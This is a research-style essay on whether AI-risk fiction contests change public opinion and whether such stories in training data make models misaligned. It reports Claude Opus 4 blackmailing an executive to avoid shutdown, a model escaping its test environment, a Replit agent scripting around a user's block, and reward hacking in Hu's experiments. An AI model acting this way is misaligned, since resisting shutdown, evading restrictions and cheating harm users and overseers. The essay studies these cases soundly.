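The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes an April 2023 study of 350 Americans who had not chosen to attend a talk. Each person saw one of seven news articles or videos about AI and extinction. The average estimate of the risk rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. An earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, described in *Paper Summary*, also found that news items raised awareness.

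Longer items tended to have more effect in the Observatory's research, though the link was weak for videos. FLI's judges often complained about length because they worried that viewers would stop watching, whereas the Observatory's participants had agreed to watch as part of a survey. Both could be right, since a long film might change more minds among those who finish it but reach fewer people.

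None of these before-and-after studies followed people for long. Over a longer period, it would also be hard to separate a film's effect from that of the news. Before seeing any of the Observatory's material, about 7 per cent of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and 12 per cent did so four months later, after ChatGPT had become famous. More recently, Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* put awareness at about a third of the American public. A funder that surveyed viewers a year apart without a control group could easily credit its film with changes that would have happened anyway.

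### Whether frightening stories backfire

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should mostly avoid talking about extinction, because reminders of death make people defensive. People also underestimate exponential growth, so stories about rapid progress seem unrealistic to them, and they struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. The researchers also worry that films full of killer robots make the danger look like something from a superhero story.

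A study in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

This is good evidence that a campaigner who has room for only one sentence should choose a different message, but it is weaker evidence against a film. The method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still make people more concerned. A single sentence also has no room for characters, who might give an audience the personal connection that the researchers think is missing.

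Newer research suggests that campaigners can combine these themes. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk moment by moment. The most successful sequence began with current issues such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes and what governments could do. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, but a screenwriter could use the same order in a plot.

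Disbelief does not seem to be the usual reaction. The average risk estimate rose in all seven of the Observatory's groups, and only six of the 89 people in the Harvard survey lowered theirs. Resignation is harder to rule out. Readers of the Doomsday packet lost confidence in safety testing. That might lead some people to demand stricter rules and others to give up, and Hou and colleagues did not ask which.

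There are some signs that fear can lead to action. In a small pilot by Noah C. Wilson, 79 per cent of people said a three-minute explainer had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80 per cent said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. But participants reported their own change of mind and could probably guess which answer he hoped for. The 2,000 emails that followed the Siliconversations video are firmer evidence because those viewers acted, although the count misses people who were too discouraged to write.

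*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is the most famous example of a frightening film that may have changed policy. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed", according to a comment on *Could realistic depictions of catastrophic AI risks*. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned a class of nuclear missiles. His depression didn't make him give up on arms control, but many other things happened in those four years, and his diary entry can't show how much the film contributed to the treaty.

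Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the film affected public opinion, but they doubt that its success carries over to AI. Two cities had already suffered nuclear attacks, and millions of people alive in 1983 remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. A superintelligence has no such precedent. Most people also watch an online film alone and at different times, rather than all at once as with a national broadcast. *Writing Doom* could still reach an influential viewer, as the earlier film reached Reagan, but FLI can't count on it.

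### A test that would cost less than one prize

A funder could find out much more by running a randomised experiment on a winning work before releasing it, when no participant could have seen it. Suppose FLI chose a work that lasts 20 minutes, the limit in its 2025 contest, and paid an outside researcher to recruit 900 adults online. A computer would assign 300 people to each of three groups:

- The first group sees the winning work.
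- The second sees a plain explanation of the same argument, of the same length.
- The third sees a 20-minute film about something else.

The difference between the first and third groups would measure the effect of the work, and the difference between the first and second would measure what the story added to the argument. Participants would report beforehand how much they knew about AI risk, so the researcher could analyze newcomers separately.

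Afterwards, participants would estimate the risk, rate their concern about present harms, and explain in their own words why an AI system might behave well only until it was powerful. To test for resignation, the survey would also ask whether they thought anything people did could make a difference. They could then follow a link to write to a politician, and the researcher would count how many did. A shorter survey a month later would measure how much of the effect lasted.

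Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a task they expected to take an hour. At that rate, the film and ten minutes of questions would cost $8.25 per person, or $7,425 for 900 people. A five-minute survey of the 750 who might return a month later would add about $1,030. The total is roughly $8,500, before the researcher's pay and the recruitment website's fees. By comparison, each grand prize in 2025 was $10,000.

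The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, the usual rule is:

People per group = 16 ÷ d²

The difference, d, is measured in standard deviations, which show how much people's answers vary. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered trial with 1,500 participants, has 250 people per group. A test with groups of that size could detect a d of about 0.25. The average effect on attitudes that Braddock and Dillard found is equivalent to about 0.39, so the test would very probably detect it. The average for health stories is only about 0.13. Detecting that would take about 1,000 people per group and cost nearly $25,000 for the first session. The gap between the story and the plain explanation may be just as small, so a test with 900 people might miss it.

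The researcher should publish the plan in advance, and FLI should agree to release the results whatever they are. The analysis should also include people who watched carelessly or failed a comprehension test. Hou and colleagues left out anyone who scored below 7 out of 9, which makes sense in a study of wording. But counting only the people who understood a film would make a confusing film look better than it was.

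For about $2,800 more, FLI could add a fourth group that sees an entry the judges rejected, since its 2024 licence also covered rejected entries. One pair of works would not prove much, but after repeating the comparison over several contests, FLI would know whether its judges can tell which works change minds.

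## The objection that warning stories end up in AI training data

Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text from the public internet. A story that warns about AI can therefore become training data for future models. Some researchers worry that such stories teach AI systems to behave like the villains in them.

### How a story could affect a model

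A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how a text continues. In post-training, its makers reward the behaviour they want, such as helpful and honest answers.

The objection mostly concerns pretraining. If the pretraining text includes thousands of stories in which an AI system deceives people to stop them from switching it off, the model learns that AI systems tend to act this way. If a company later tells the model that it is an AI and puts it in a similar situation, the model may continue the pattern. A funder who pays for another such story would then add slightly to the risk the story warns about.

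Alex Turner, who studies the problem at Google DeepMind, raised this objection in March 2025 under the name TurnTrout, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He considers it "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real, according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Turner points out that the misbehaviour researchers find in AI systems closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, or researchers may look mainly for what they expect to find, but the predictions may also have helped cause the behaviour.

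Models can act on statements about AI in their training data. According to Transformer, researchers trained one on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told it that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found something similar by accident. During training, a Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, and the company needed extra measures to stop it. However, the model had probably learned this from research transcripts rather than fiction.

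A science fiction writer who commented on the article thought the idea was mistaken. The writer argued that AI behaves badly in fiction for the same reason it might in reality, because gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. The chess machine in *Writing Doom* would have reason to resist its makers even if nobody had ever written a story about such a machine. Both explanations could be true, but if the writer is right, removing the stories would leave most of the danger in place.

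### An experiment with the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues report what they call the first controlled study of the idea. They trained four versions of a small language model, each on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the text about AI. One version received ordinary web text, and another received the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out.

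The other two received the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of AI-generated documents, or 1 per cent of the total. In one set, AI systems took misaligned actions such as deceiving people or seeking power, while in the other they behaved well in similar situations. The documents included science fiction and film plots as well as research papers, news articles and lectures.

The researchers then tested each version on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one question, based on the forecast *AI 2027*, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

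| Training text | Situations the extra documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the extra documents about misaligned AI only moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. They had no effect on situations they did not cover. This is weak evidence that more stories about bad AI do harm. The filter made a bigger difference, which suggests that the huge amount of existing text about AI matters. But the filter also removed news and research, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from stories.

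The objection looked weaker still after post-training, when the version with extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the version trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, however, some of the harm lasted. The benefit of extra documents about well-behaved AI also lasted. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with those documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version.

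These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and a model's choice between two written answers is much easier to test than what it does when it can act. The researchers also had the resources to train each version only once, so they don't know how much the scores would vary by chance.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic brought the objection to a much wider audience in May 2026. A year earlier, it had put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model found emails about an executive's plan to shut it down, and others implying that he was having an affair. In up to 96 per cent of runs, Claude threatened to expose him. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* quotes Anthropic's new explanation that the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in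 self-preservation".

The company's researchers were more cautious in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), writing that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction. They also blamed their own post-training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared Claude to act independently with tools such as email. They think the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story. In a related test, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

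To change these expectations, the researchers trained models on AI-generated stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Many of the stories, which were not about blackmail, described ordinary difficult conversations and showed the AI's reasons as well as its actions. Training on a large set of such stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements from training on the constitution also lasted through later training.

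These results show that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail. To test that, Anthropic would have had to train a model without the bad stories and see whether it still made threats. The scenario also reads like a thriller, with a secret affair and a deadline, and plenty of thrillers without AI involve blackmail. In its public statement, Anthropic was more confident than its evidence allows and placed the original blame on other people's writing.

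Some people quickly turned the explanation against those who warn about AI. Thubron (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, reports that Elon Musk wrote, "So it was Yud's fault?", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too." A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* had feared that people would use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who speculated about evil AI.

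### Whether later training solves the problem

The AI Futures Project had often heard the objection because its forecast, *AI 2027*, includes a branch in which AI takes over. The group argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude behaves mostly like the helpful assistant its makers trained it to be, and very little like the Terminator.

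The group also discusses Hu's 2025 experiment at Anthropic, which trained Claude on invented documents about reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Documents that described Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more. But the effect dropped sharply after every type of post-training that dealt with the model's behaviour.

One commenter replied that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations its post-training did not cover. Anthropic's account of the blackmail supports this. Post-training is therefore a good answer to the objection only for situations the company prepared for, or that the training happens to generalise to. A superintelligence would face many situations that nobody had foreseen.

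Post-training can also cause problems. AI Futures Project describes an AI agent used at the software company Replit that kept trying to edit a file after its users had told it not to. When they blocked its access, it wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade them to make the edit. The group thinks that training models to succeed at hard tasks encourages this kind of persistence, and a contest that paid only for cheerful stories would not prevent it.

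### How much text the contests add

The contests of 2024 and 2025 drew about 480 entries between them. Many were videos, games or pictures, which contain little text unless somebody transcribes or describes them. But suppose each entry put 3,500 words online, the limit for written work in 2025:

480 × 3,500 = 1.68 million words, or about 2.2 million tokens

Aaron Silverbook, who runs a project to publish AI-generated fiction, made a rough guess at how much fiction about AI already exists. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he assumes that a typical training set has about a trillion words, of which perhaps a billion are science fiction about AI. He guesses that AI misbehaves in about 70 per cent of that fiction, or 700 million words. The contest entries would add about 0.24 per cent to those 700 million words. Nobody has checked Silverbook's figures. They leave out news,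 research and forum posts about dangerous AI, so the entries' share of all text about dangerous AI is probably smaller.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, 5.5 billion tokens of documents about misaligned AI raised the small model's score from 45 to 51 per cent. That is about 2,500 times as much text as all the entries contain. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text, the entries would raise the score by about 0.002 percentage points, and by less in a larger training set.

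The effect may not be proportional to the amount of text, and a famous work also leads to reviews, summaries and discussions. Even if these were ten times as long as the entries, the total would be less than 3 per cent of the fiction in Silverbook's estimate. A story might have more influence if a later model identified with a character. One expert told AI Futures Project that this is a bigger concern for texts that name a real model, as some of Anthropic's research does. Captain Zara's ship and the machine in *Writing Doom* are invented, so they are less likely to cause this problem.

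### Paying for stories in which AI behaves well

If bad examples in training data can make a model worse, adding good ones should improve it. The AI Futures Project ended one argument in a post by suggesting that people could give an AI a million stories about AI systems cooperating with humans. Scott Alexander, who helped write the post, thought of the suggestion as a joke, but he then gave Silverbook $5,000 for about five thousand novels about AI going well, as he announced in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

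Silverbook had estimated that a 100,000-word book would cost a few dollars to generate, and that about $7,000 could double the amount of fiction about well-behaved AI on the internet. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, he described the first results, 5,000 novels that retell existing plots, including *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion who doesn't turn evil. His team used existing plots because the models were bad at stopping at the right point, and plots the models made up tended to become shapeless.

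His team later produced 40,000 short stories of about 10,000 words each, set in places such as ancient Egypt and Song Dynasty China, in which angelic beings are always kind to humans. Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' paper, planned to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings. This was meant to bypass the model's expectations about AI.

According to Silverbook's second report, *Special Persona Training*, the results were mildly positive, but the stories seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings were always good. Silverbook became more pessimistic about using fiction to shape a model's character. He also thought it was a problem that the method gives a model false information about what it is.

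Anthropic's stories seem to have worked better, perhaps because they explained an AI's reasons or because Anthropic combined them with other documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features matter. They also found that training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma reduced misaligned behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of practice on situations like the tests.

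Silverbook's two collections contain about a billion tokens, roughly 450 times the estimate for all the contest entries. The $5,000 grant covered only part of the cost of generating them, but it was just 7 per cent of what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid in prizes in 2024. A funder worried about its warning stories could therefore pay for far more text about well-behaved AI at little extra cost. It would do better to give that text directly to companies and researchers than to publish it across the internet, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding such text near the end of pretraining. Silverbook has since turned to prizes too, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 426* advertises his project's $10,000 contest for the best AI-generated fiction.

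### What companies and funders can do

AI companies can deal with this problem much more easily than writers can, because they choose the training data. They could filter out stories about hostile AI, or label them as bad examples. Transformer reports that a filter needs to catch about 90 per cent of such text to work, but that a model can learn from labelled examples to recognise unlabelled ones.

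Adding good examples to the training data may work better than filtering it. It helped much more in Tice and colleagues' experiment, possibly because many of the added documents show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, which filtering alone doesn't provide. A cautionary story could include the same choice without becoming less frightening, for example by having one AI system refuse to join another in deceiving people.

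Website owners can also try to block the programs that collect training data, though no method is completely reliable. FLI could do this for the works on its own site, but not for copies elsewhere.

AI Futures Project argues that getting people to think about the future of AI matters much more than the tiny effect of adding one more story to the training data. It adds that if a superintelligence's behaviour ever depends on such details of its training, its makers have already failed. The benefit of a public warning is also uncertain, because little is known about how FLI's winners affected people's views. But the harm from a few hundred entries appears so small that even a modest benefit would outweigh it. The objection is much stronger as advice to AI companies than as a reason to stop paying for cautionary fiction.

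FLI's 2025 rules show no sign of responding to Turner's essay, published six months earlier, and they even required winners to publish their work online. Several contests in 2026 asked for hopeful stories, but Existential Hope's stated reason concerned human readers, not AI training.
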